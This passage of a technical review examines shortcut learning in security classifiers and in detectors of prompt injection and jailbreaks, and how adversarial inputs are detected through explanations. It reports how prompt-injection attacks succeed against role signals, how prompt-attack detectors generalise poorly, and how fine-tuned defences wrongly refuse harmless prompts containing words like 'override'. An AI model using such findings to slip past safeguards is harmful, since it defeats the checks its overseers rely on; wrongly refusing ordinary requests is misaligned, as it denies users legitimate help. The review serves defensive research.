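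The researchers then patched activations along the direction that separates the two roles to see whether the model would choose a different tool. In layers 18 to 22, this changed between 82% and 98% of choices. Patching everything except that direction changed only 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, patching along the direction never changed the choice, although a probe could already detect the role before the layers where patching worked.

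The direction must have carried information about the requested tool as well as the role, because both requests in each pair came from the user, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation. The result therefore doesn't show that the later layers use the role to decide what to do.

Yu and colleagues tested the role direction on simulated attacks. Weakening it during their own controlled attacks cut the success rate from 46% to 26%. In more realistic attacks through Slack messages, weakening it left the success rate near its starting level of 34.6%, even though the role signal was easy to read. Using a direction estimated from the difference between successful and failed Slack attacks lowered the rate to 21.2%.

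Different detectors of prompt injection rely on different signals. PIShield applies a linear classifier to the activations at the last token of the prompt, while Attention Tracker uses attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of a text when processing another. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) concludes that the signals such methods use are related but not equivalent. The result of a causal test on one signal therefore may not hold for a detector that uses another.

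Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, studied how the small language model Gemma-2-2b labels C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They compared how its attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, behaved on the two classes. The five heads that differed most all focused more sharply on safe code. The researchers concluded that the model mainly recognises signs of safety, and labels code as vulnerable when these "safety detectors" find nothing.

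They then ablated parts of the model and tested it on functions that it had originally labelled correctly:

| Ablated part | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Attention head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row contradicts the conclusion. The head in that row is one of the five supposed safety detectors. If the model labelled code as vulnerable because its safety detectors found nothing, switching one off should have made it label safe code as vulnerable. Instead, nearly all the safe functions kept their label, and more than a third of the vulnerable ones were relabelled as safe. The head was more active on safe code, but that did not mean it pushed the model towards "safe".

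A simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer "safe" when something disrupts it. The percentages in the table fit a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If this set consisted of all the functions the model had labelled correctly, out of 236 vulnerable and 236 safe ones, the model had found only 35% of the vulnerable functions and was already strongly biased towards "safe". The ablation results include no comparison with randomly chosen heads or neurons, so they can't show whether the ablated parts have a special role in detecting vulnerabilities or whether similar damage elsewhere would have had the same effect.

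## Shortcuts found in malware, network and prompt classifiers

Researchers usually test a classifier on data from the same source as its training data. If that source contains a shortcut, so do the test data, and a classifier that relies on the shortcut will score well. Explanations have exposed many such cases, but the evidence behind them comes in three kinds that are easy to confuse:

- **A high attribution.** An explanation gives a lot of credit to a feature that shouldn't matter. The explanation may be wrong about the model.
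- **A failure on new data.** The classifier does badly on inputs from another source. It must have relied on something that changed, but two sources usually differ in many ways at once.
- **A changed score after an intervention.** Someone changes only the suspected feature, and the score moves. This shows that the model uses the feature, at least on those inputs.

Even intervening on a feature can't show that it is a shortcut, because changing a good sign of malware, such as the SEND_SMS permission, also changes the score. Someone who knows the files or protocols has to judge whether the feature has a stable connection with malicious behaviour.

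### How shortcuts get into security data

Security researchers often have to collect malicious and benign examples from different sources. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers and found that 90% had at least some problem with unrepresentative data. They found clear cases of shortcuts in only 20%, but they often couldn't tell because the original researchers hadn't tried to explain their models' decisions.

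The Drebin-type model that treated play.google.com as a sign that an app was benign was trained on such a mixture. When Arp and colleagues replaced the malware, which came from Chinese markets, with malicious apps from Google Play and retrained the model, its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were benign. The shortcut probably explains part of the drop in detection, but malware on Google Play has already got past Google's checks, so it may be harder to detect regardless of the shortcut.

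Another experiment in the same review changed the suspected feature directly. It tested two systems that identify programmers from their source code, using entries to a programming competition. Many contestants paste the same personal template into every entry, including code that the entry never uses. Removing the unused code from the test files cut the systems' accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, which shows that the systems had relied heavily on a largely unnecessary shortcut.

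Simple baselines can also raise the suspicion that a classifier relies on shortcuts. LRP explanations of VulDeePecker, the network that detects vulnerable code, gave high relevance to brackets and commas, which are common in both safe and vulnerable code. Arp and colleagues then trained a linear model on sequences of three tokens. At the same false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. Because the linear model used only three tokens at a time, its better result suggests that VulDeePecker did not learn from the order of tokens across a whole snippet, as it was designed to do.

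### Replacing a classifier with a small tree

Attributions explain one decision at a time, and a shortcut that affects a whole class may be hard to spot that way. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, took a different approach. Their program, Trustee, fits a surrogate model to the entire classifier. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a label. Trustee needs only the classifier's answers and a dataset, normally the training data:

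1. It runs the classifier on the data and uses the classifier's answers as the labels.
2. It draws a random sample, typically 30% of the data, grows a tree on part of it and tests the tree on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree disagrees with the classifier, it adds those examples to the data again, so that later trees see more of them.
4. After about 50 rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree that best matches the classifier. It then prunes this tree to the k branches that cover the most inputs, with k = 10 as a starting point.
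5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 about ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against an unrepresentative sample. In a test without this step, most of the trees from 50 runs on the same classifier agreed with one another, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree matches the classifier. For labels, it is the F1 score of the tree's predictions measured against the classifier's. For numerical outputs, it is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the tree reproduces. A tree with a fidelity of 1.00 repeats all the classifier's predictions on the data, including the wrong ones.

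A surrogate can match a detector's outputs without using the same features. Suppose that in some dataset, the apps with SEND_SMS are exactly the apps that contact the suspicious address. A tree that checks only whether an app contacts the address then matches the linear toy detector on every app, so it has perfect fidelity. But it is wrong about every intervention on that feature. It predicts that removing the address would make any malicious app benign, while the detector would still classify the app as malware, because an app with SEND_SMS scores at least 0.0 even without the address, and that counts as malware.

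### Network classifiers under Trustee

The result was very similar for a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from ordinary traffic. The network took as input the first 784 bytes of each session in a public dataset, ISCX VPN-nonVPN, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all its decisions with a decision tree that used only three of those bytes.

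Jacobs and colleagues identified what those bytes represented. Recordings of ordinary traffic always began with an Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses of the two machines. About 90% of the VPN recordings had no such header, so the rest of their bytes were shifted. Byte 49, the first one the tree checked, held the transport protocol in most VPN sessions and part of a hardware address in ordinary ones. Neither field indicates whether traffic is going through a VPN.

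They then gave the three bytes in the VPN sessions values typical of ordinary traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it should have mislabelled every VPN session. Its F1 score stayed at exactly 0.955. Only changes to longer stretches had an effect:

| Bytes altered | F1 score of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

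The tree led the researchers to a real defect in the dataset, but it did not accurately describe how the network used that defect. The shifted headers leave traces in dozens of bytes, and the network evidently did not depend on any three of them. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because a session that begins with 128 scrambled bytes is an off-manifold input. Still, the network performed poorly even though more than 80% of the bytes were intact.

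*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) re-examined the dataset, which remains popular, and found identifiers that can reveal the class, with shortcuts that differ between applications. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) cites recent evidence that models of encrypted traffic rely on correlations created when researchers assemble and split their datasets.

Heartbleed was a flaw that made servers send back pieces of their memory in reply to a short message. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 detected Heartbleed attacks perfectly, but the test data contained as few as three of them. Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes. Pruned to its three largest branches, it identified Heartbleed by the size of the largest packet from the server. This is a sensible sign, since the leaked memory makes the reply large. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated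 the attacks almost as well. That total was high because the attack tool had never closed its connections.

Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks in which the connection closed after the server's reply. The forest missed all of them. Their packets were about as large as those in the old attacks, so a detector that followed the pruned tree should have caught them. The forest must have depended on the timing, or on something related to it, much more than the tree did.

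Their third case, nPrintML, represents every bit of a packet's header as a separate feature, 4,480 in all. It scored 0.999 on the same dataset. The top of its tree consisted of bits from the "time to live" field, a counter that starts at a value set by the operating system and drops by one at every router. The attacks had come from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so the counter distinguished them. The researchers repeatedly removed the most important features and retrained until only one optional part of the header was left, and the score was still 0.990. This is evidence about the dataset more than about the original model, because it shows that the dataset contains so many shortcuts that removing a few barely lowers the score.

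nPrintML's average F1 score was 0.282 on traffic from a university campus, and it recognised none of the denial-of-service attacks. The tree points to a plausible reason for the model's poor results on port scans, which are probes for open services. Most scans in the training data consisted of one packet, and the model seems to have learned that a missing second packet means a scan. Most of the campus scans had a second packet. The cause of the other errors is less clear, because the campus traffic differed from the training data in almost every way and its labels came from another intrusion detector.

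The cleanest intervention was on Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from several neural networks. Its developers tested it on a simulated outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Trustee's decision tree for Kitsune, with a fidelity of 0.94 after pruning, relied on how many packets a device had sent recently. When the researchers spread out some of the attack's packets in time without changing their order, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of harmless traffic. Arp and colleagues noticed that all benign activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins. Although a high packet rate is a reasonable sign of a flooding attack, this makes the contrast unrealistically sharp. A simple rule that flags unusual packet counts did about as well as Kitsune overall, and better at low false-positive rates.

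Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a tree without obvious shortcuts doesn't prove a classifier is trustworthy, that an expert has to interpret the tree, and that a handful of reproducible models can't represent the whole field.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that Trustee's results depend on the classifier it examines. Their own tool, BiasSeeker, uses no classifier. It measures how much each packet field reveals about the label, ranks the fields, and leaves an expert to sort the top ones into types of shortcut. They applied it to 19 public datasets. They argue that a model can exploit a field only if the field carries information about the label, so shortcuts should rank near the top. But the ranking can miss shortcuts, because a weak association can rank low and still matter, and some features carry information only in combination, like the hour of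 the day in the earlier example of a network detector. A high rank also doesn't show that any model uses the field, as Ravuru and Srivastava found with word patterns in text. BiasSeeker is therefore best seen as a way to choose which features to test.

### Domain names that no person typed

The most complete investigation so far concerns domain names. Some malware finds its operator's server by generating thousands of names and trying them one by one. The operator registers one in advance, but defenders would have to block them all. Defenders therefore use classifiers to recognise generated names from their characters alone. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) studied the best of these classifiers at the time, a neural network that detected 99.98% of generated names at a false-positive rate of 0.26%.

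The malicious domain names came from 106 generation algorithms, and the benign ones were failed look-ups recorded at a German university in late 2017. Drichel and Meyer compared 20 white-box explanation methods and chose five, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. Each method gave every character in a name a relevance score. The researchers grouped names with similar explanations, reviewed the groups, and identified five suspected biases: the length of the name, the number of dots, the prefix "www.", the ending (such as .com), and whether the name was valid.

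The researchers followed up most of these findings with experiments. Benign domain names contained 7.1 dots on average and malicious ones 1.1. To test whether this difference affected the classifier, they generated names in the style of one malware family at every possible length. The share labelled benign jumped at 69, 133 and 197 characters, the lengths at which a valid name needs another dot, and declined in between. The number of dots therefore seems to have influenced the classifier more than length did.

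The prefix "www." was rare in the training data, occurring in 3,382 benign names and 183 malicious ones out of about 1.2 million. But when the researchers added it to 585,907 malicious names that the classifier had detected, the classifier labelled 74% of them benign. This is unusually good evidence of a shortcut, because only the prefix changed and malware could really use the resulting names.

Mirai's domain names provided a natural experiment because they end in .online, .support or .tech, while the rest of the name is always generated in the same way. Classifiers trained without Mirai names detected every one ending in .online or .tech and missed every one ending in .support. Excluding the Mirai names had left no .support or .tech names in the training data. The explanations suggest that the .tech names were detected by luck, because they end in "ch" like Swiss addresses, which were mostly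 malicious in the training data.

Drichel and Meyer then measured what the classifier could do without these clues. They removed invalid names and kept only one example of each registered domain. After that they also removed parts of the names, down to the part that the owner registers ("example" in www.example.com):

| What the classifier sees | Malicious names detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
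| Full names, original data | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Full names, cleaned data | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| Names without the ending | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| Registered part and ending | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Registered part only | 88.82% | 10.54% |

Cleaning the data raised false positives sixteenfold before the researchers hid anything from the classifier. Much of the original score came from easy benign examples, such as invalid names and the university's domain.

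The version limited to the registered part did better in a realistic test. Drichel and Meyer trained it on data from 2017 and applied it to 311 million benign names from a company network 17 months later. It detected 86% of malicious names at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It caught every name from three of the four malware families that were new since its training, but only 15% from the fourth. The false-positive rate amounts to about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the 1.2 million malicious names in the test. They conclude that nobody should act on a single flagged name.

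### Empty space in Windows programs

There is less recent evidence for Windows malware. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) examined MalConv and BBDNN, two networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of prepared features. The study used Integrated Gradients to measure how much relevance the networks gave to compiled code and to three parts of the file that should not matter: the DOS header, which exists for compatibility with old systems; slack bytes, the filler a compiler leaves between sections; and the overlay, data appended to the end of the file.

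For each part, they squared the attributions of its bytes, added them up and divided by the total for the file:

| Network | Files | Compiled code | Slack bytes | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% |

Code received about half of the relevance, and filler received up to two fifths of it in benign files. The overlay always received zero, but this is probably uninformative because the overlay is at the end of the file, which the networks rarely read. MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN the first 100 kilobytes, and most of the files were longer than a megabyte.

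The analysis covered only 420 files, half of them malicious, and all the benign ones came from the system folder of a fresh copy of Windows 11. The large share for slack bytes may therefore reflect how Microsoft builds its programs. The measure also favours large regions, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge, and squaring removes the sign that would show whether a byte counted towards "malicious" or "benign". Above all, nobody changed the slack bytes to see whether the scores moved. The result would be easy to interpret, because changing these bytes doesn't affect how a program runs. Without that test, the figures give reason to suspect that the networks depend on slack bytes, but they don't measure how much.

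### Prompt classifiers and the datasets they recognise

Developers of prompt classifiers often combine many small datasets, which creates a new version of the app-market problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including prompt injections, requests for harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

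The classifiers were linear probes on language model activations. Under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others, the combined AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

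Combining scores from separately trained probes may account for some of this, since their scores needn't be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1.2 to 25.4 points. It fell even on datasets with both kinds of prompts, so one-sided datasets can't be the only cause. InjecAgent is a set of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools. Without any training on that dataset, the probe on Llama detected 98.9% of the instructions and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Both probes had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation.

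To look for the cause, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on a typical token. A classifier trained on these features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

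Fomin then checked which features keep their importance when a dataset is missing. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ with all datasets)

where w is the feature's coefficient in the probe. A feature whose coefficient drops from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.05. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends a lot on the cut-off: on Llama the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

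When Fomin removed all 14 features, performance changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap, and suggests that other features made up for them. Low retention may show only that a feature has substitutes, because when several features carry similar information, retraining can move weight from one to another without much change in the predictions.

Shortcuts may not explain all of the gap. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a type of attack, so a probe may miss attempts to extract a password because it was never trained on any. Either way, cross-validation scores on mixed collections of prompts are weak evidence of performance on prompts from a new source.

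Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, changing one property of harmless prompts at a time. They studied language models fine-tuned to reject injected instructions. When a prompt contained two ordinary exam questions, a Llama 3 model with the StruQ defence refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Adding one word common in attacks, such as "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%, while technical terms of similar length did not.

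These results show that position and wording affect the decision. Whether position is a shortcut is debatable, because injected instructions usually come after the user's own, and a model that is more likely to flag the second request is partly doing what it was trained to do. Reliance on single words is a clearer failure.

### A detector of instructional style

Some detectors examine a language model's answer instead of the prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a linear detector on word frequencies to recognise answers produced by successful jailbreaks. Its weights can be read directly, like Drebin's. None of the 50 words and phrases that counted most towards "jailbroken" referred to anything harmful. About a third were typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". Phrases of refusal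 and academic words such as "therefore" counted towards "safe". One heavily weighted term, "url_0", was apparently left over from data processing.

This explains some of the detector's mistakes, such as flagging a polite refusal that listed places to get help and missing harmful answers written as stories or descriptions. A detector trained on answers from a small Qwen model scored 0.95 on a larger Qwen model but 0.52, barely better than chance, on Gemma.

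The labels may be part of the problem. Luo and Gowda labelled answers with automatic rules, one of which looked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the detector may have learned that rule's definition of a jailbreak. The weights also rest on very few examples, so it is doubtful how much any single weight means. One of the language models produced 16 successful jailbreaks and another produced four, and only four of these 20 answers contained any of the typical instructional phrases the researchers checked for.

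### Which cases have which evidence

The table leaves out the programmer-identification systems and VulDeePecker, which don't label inputs as malicious.

| Classifier | What the explanation pointed to | Result on new data | Result of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin-type detector | A Google Play address | Detection fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, after retraining | None |
| VPN detector | Three bytes | None | No change for the three bytes, large drop for the first 128 |
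| Heartbleed detector | Large packets | All 1,000 new attacks missed | Closing the connection hid the attack, although the packets stayed large |
| nPrintML | Time-to-live bits | F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.282 | Only removal with retraining |
| Kitsune | Packet counts | None | Anomaly scores fell to the benign range |
| Domain-name classifier | Dots, "www.", endings | Names from an unseen family missed if they ended in .support | 74% of detections lost |
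| MalConv and BBDNN | Slack bytes, DOS header | None | None |
| Prompt probes | Features with low retention | Area under the curve fell by 8 to 16.5 points | Almost no change |
| Fine-tuned prompt defences | No explanation used | Worse on unfamiliar topics | Up to 90% of harmless second questions refused |
| Word-frequency detector | Instructional phrases | Poor transfer to some models | None |

Only the domain-name study has all three kinds of evidence for the same features. In the VPN, Heartbleed and prompt-probe cases, the classifier had a problem, but an intervention did not confirm the features that the explanation had identified, and removing only those features would not have fixed the problem.

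Explanations were most useful in these studies for suggesting hypotheses. Drichel and Meyer would probably not have thought to test "www." if whole groups of explanations had not highlighted it, and the three bytes led Jacobs and colleagues to the missing Ethernet headers.

### Whether to keep a shortcut that works

A shortcut can still help detect malware. Drichel and Meyer call the endings of domain names "perfectly valid signals" because malicious and benign names differ in their endings. With such clues removed and only the registered part of the name left, the classifier missed two malware families completely. Wang and colleagues also argue against deleting every suspicious field, since some become useful again after a simple conversion, such as from absolute to relative values.

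The argument depends on where the correlation comes from. The missing Ethernet headers were an accident of how someone recorded the VPN traffic, and no other network would have the same pattern, so that shortcut has no value outside the benchmark. The scarcity of "www." in generated names is a property of real malware, so it helps until malware authors change it. They can do that easily, and a defender can't tell in advance when they will.

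Shortcuts can also fail without any effort by an adversary. Mirai's developers didn't choose .support to beat this classifier, but the classifier missed those names when the Mirai family was absent from its training data. A shortcut can also harm innocent people, such as a user whose prompt happens to contain the word "override".

Drichel and Meyer propose running two domain-name classifiers side by side, one on the full name and one on the registered part only, to keep the shortcut's benefit and get some warning when it disappears. If only the full-name classifier raises an alarm, the shortcut may have caught a family that the other classifier can't recognise. If only the restricted classifier raises an alarm, someone may be exploiting the shortcut. But the restricted classifier had a 10.5% false-positive rate on the cleaned data, so most alarms it raises alone will be false unless an analyst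 can combine results from many names looked up by the same computer.

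## Detecting adversarial inputs by their explanations

An explanation might reveal an adversarial input even when the score does not. The toy app padded with a harmless permission has the same score as a benign app with only an odd network address, but the features contribute very differently to the two scores.

Several detectors of adversarial inputs are based on the hypothesis that an altered input gets its label for different reasons than natural inputs with that label, and that its explanation therefore looks abnormal.

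### Predictive but fragile features

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) connects the hypothesis to a theory that Ilyas and colleagues proposed the same year. A robust feature, such as the wheels in a photo of a car, predicts the label and is hard to change. Fragile features also predict the label, but a small alteration can change them drastically. In photos, they are often faint patterns that people don't notice. A network learns to use both kinds because it is trained to use anything that predicts the label. An attacker who can alter a photo only slightly will change the fragile features and leave the robust ones mostly intact. If this is right, the explanation of an altered photo should give fragile features unusual weight.

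The theory also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile features.

Whether a feature is fragile in malware detection depends on whether the malware's author can change it, not on how visible the change is. The harmless permission in the toy example is predictive because benign apps often have it, and fragile because any app can request it. SEND_SMS is robust against someone who commits text-message fraud, because the fraud requires that permission.

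The hypothesis can't hold for every altered input. Suppose a piece of spyware has all three features of the toy detector but needs only the network address. If its author drops the other two, its feature vector becomes identical to that of the benign app with the odd address. Attribution methods use only the vector and the model, so they can't distinguish the two apps. The hypothesis can hold only where limits on the changes force an altered input to keep traces of the original, as the limits used in image research usually do.

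### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues tested the idea on two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, and one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They explained the classifiers' outputs using the neurons in the next-to-last layer instead of the pixels, because these neurons respond to higher-level features. They computed a SHAP value for each neuron and each of the ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 neurons in this layer, which gives 640 values per image. These values are the image's signature, and the researchers trained a second neural network to label signatures as natural or adversarial.

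For CIFAR-10, the second network trained on 19,463 natural images and 10,134 adversarial images that the researchers made with various standard attacks. On new images its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.966, and on MNIST it was 0.967. They then left out one combination of attack and distance measure at a time and tested on the missing one. The AUC was about the same, at 0.965 for CIFAR-10 and 0.973 for MNIST. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the training data can still contain the same attack with another distance measure, and several of the attacks are closely related.

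In one example, an attack altered an image of a car so that the network labeled it a cat. The image's signature kept two of the five rows typical of cars and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the two surviving rows correspond to robust features.

It is also unclear how much SHAP contributes to detection. Only a linear step separates this layer from the ten class scores, which the network then converts to probabilities. For a linear step, interventional SHAP multiplies each neuron's distance from its average by a fixed weight. If computed before the conversion to probabilities, the 640 SHAP values therefore contain no information that the 64 activations lack. The experiment may have shown mainly that adversarial images produce unusual activations, and little about explanations. Training the same detector on the activations would have shown whether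 SHAP improves detection.

Fidel and colleagues left the study of attacks adapted to their detector to future work. They note that such attacks are not trivial because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable. This hinders attackers who rely on gradients but does not guarantee protection against others.

### The spread of leave-one-out attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, start from the pixels and use the simplest possible attribution. Leave-one-out sets one feature to zero and records the drop in the probability of the predicted class c:

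φᵢ(x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with xᵢ = 0)

Yang and colleagues noticed that these attributions vary more within an adversarial image than within a natural one. The toy detector shows the same effect if we apply the formula to its score. The padded app's attributions for the four possible features are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.98. The benign app's are 0, 1.5, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.65. To measure this variation, they mainly use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flag an image if this range exceeds a threshold.

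"ML-LOO: Detecting Adversarial Examples with Feature Attribution" conjectures that attacks push images into an unstable region near the decision boundary, where many pixels pull the prediction in different directions. If so, the spread of the pixels' effects should be a poor sign of an attack when the network is very confident in the wrong label, and experiments confirmed this. The full version of ML-LOO therefore also measures how each pixel affects neurons in the middle layers, where some uncertainty remains. A logistic regression combines the spreads for the different neurons into one score.

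For each attack, Yang and colleagues made 2,000 adversarial images from images that the network had classified correctly. They trained the regression on half of these, with their originals, and tested it on the other half. The six attacks included one by Carlini and Wagner that looks for very small alterations. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.964 and 1.000 for all six attacks on two networks.

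Those figures do not show the large differences at low false-positive rates. The table gives the share of Carlini-Wagner images that ML-LOO detected. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images and network | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
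| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

Despite a strong AUC of 0.958, the detector missed 93% of the adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is already too high for many security tasks.

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks with mixed confidence levels and attacks that were missing from the training data, but not attacks designed to evade ML-LOO. Applying the method to malware would also take a lot of computation, since it runs the classifier one extra time for every feature. MalConv reads up to a megabyte of a file, so removing one byte at a time could take about a million runs.

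### Removing filters one at a time

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, replaces attribution with an intervention inside the network. Image networks contain filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern anywhere in the image. CausAdv removes one filter of the last convolutional layer at a time, a form of ablation, and measures the effect on the probability of the predicted class:

CI = P − P′

P is the original probability and P′ is the probability without the filter. Debbi calls a filter causal if its CI is positive. CausAdv needs no adversarial images for training. For each class, it uses the image that the network classifies most confidently as a prototype and compares new images with it. The main test flags an image if its CI values correlate poorly with the prototype's.

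Debbi tested CausAdv with five attacks on 6,000 photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and four attacks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, CausAdv detected 66% to 100% of the altered images, but it also flagged 29.8% of the natural ones. On CIFAR-10, it detected 70% to 88% of the altered images and flagged 10.1% of the natural ones.

The CIFAR-10 detection rates are hard to interpret because most of the altered images had not fooled the network. In one test, an attack called BIM altered 10,000 images but changed the network's prediction for only 1,049. CausAdv flagged 8,414 of the 10,000, a detection rate of 84%, and missed 1,586. The published figures therefore don't rule out that it missed every image that fooled the network, although that is unlikely.

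Two more of CausAdv's tests found large differences between natural and adversarial images that may be of little use for detection. The first flags an image if none of its most important filters are also among the prototype's most important. Only 16 to 61 of the images altered by the PGD attack passed, compared with 1,400 to 1,675 of the 6,000 natural images, so the test would wrongly flag at least 72% of natural images. The second flags images with no causal filters, and it caught every ImageNet image altered by another attack, BIM. This is probably because BIM makes the network so confident that removing one filter barely changes the probability. If so, the test detects extreme confidence, which an attacker may not need.

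Debbi also equates causal filters with robust features. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a positive CI shows only that the network uses a filter for this prediction, and according to Ilyas and colleagues, networks use fragile features too.

### From images to network traffic

All three detectors work on images, where an attack can adjust each pixel independently. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to network traffic in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*. They used CIC-IoT2023, a dataset recorded from 105 internet-connected devices in a controlled testbed, to train a neural network to separate malicious from benign flows by 39 features.

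Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It trains only on the SHAP values of unaltered flows. If z is the list of SHAP values for a new flow and ẑ the reconstruction, the flow's anomaly score is

s = ‖z − ẑ‖²

An unusual explanation should be hard to reconstruct and so get a high score. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02, and 99% of unaltered validation flows scored below it. The detector caught between 99.0% and 100% of the 10,000 altered flows for each of three attacks. It wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered flows, a false-positive rate of 0.45%.

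The attacks changed the explanations a great deal. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for unaltered flows, but second for one attack and fourth for another. However, the paper reports identical SHAP values for all 39 features in two of the three attacks, which is implausible and probably a copying error.

A more serious problem is that the detector, by the paper's definition, learned only from explanations of malicious flows. The classifier labels any flow that evades it "benign", so in use the detector would have to check flows with that label. Nearly all of them really are benign, and the detector never learned what their explanations look like. If the 10,000 unaltered test flows were also malicious, the 0.45% false alarm rate doesn't measure how often ordinary traffic would set off the detector. Even if the rate holds for ordinary traffic, a network with a million flows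 a day would get 4,500 false alarms daily.

The altered flows may also have been too easy to spot. The attacks changed feature values directly, including those that record a flow's protocol, and nobody checked whether real traffic could have the resulting values. If many of the values were impossible, simple rules like those of El-Mahmoud and colleagues might have caught the altered flows without using explanations. The attacks also used full access to the classifier but were not designed to evade the autoencoder.

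Comparable tests on malware seem scarce, and the image results may not carry over. Malware authors can add as much as they like to a file, and removing what the malware doesn't need can bring it closer to benign software. Mohseni and colleagues argue that SHAP explanations of malware need a stated data distribution and checks by domain experts. A detector that learns what normal explanations look like depends on both, and it may raise false alarms whenever ordinary software changes.

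### The dispute over AmI

AmI has had more outside scrutiny than any of these detectors. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built it for VGG-Face, a network that recognises people in photos. They reasoned that the network should recognise a face by its eyes, nose and mouth, and that an adversarial image must get its label in some other way.

AmI first identifies the neurons that correspond to each facial feature. For the nose, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photo with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed most. They then copied the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed least. Neurons in both groups became "witnesses" for the nose. AmI then builds a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons. If the two versions identify different people in the same photo,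 AmI flags the photo as adversarial.

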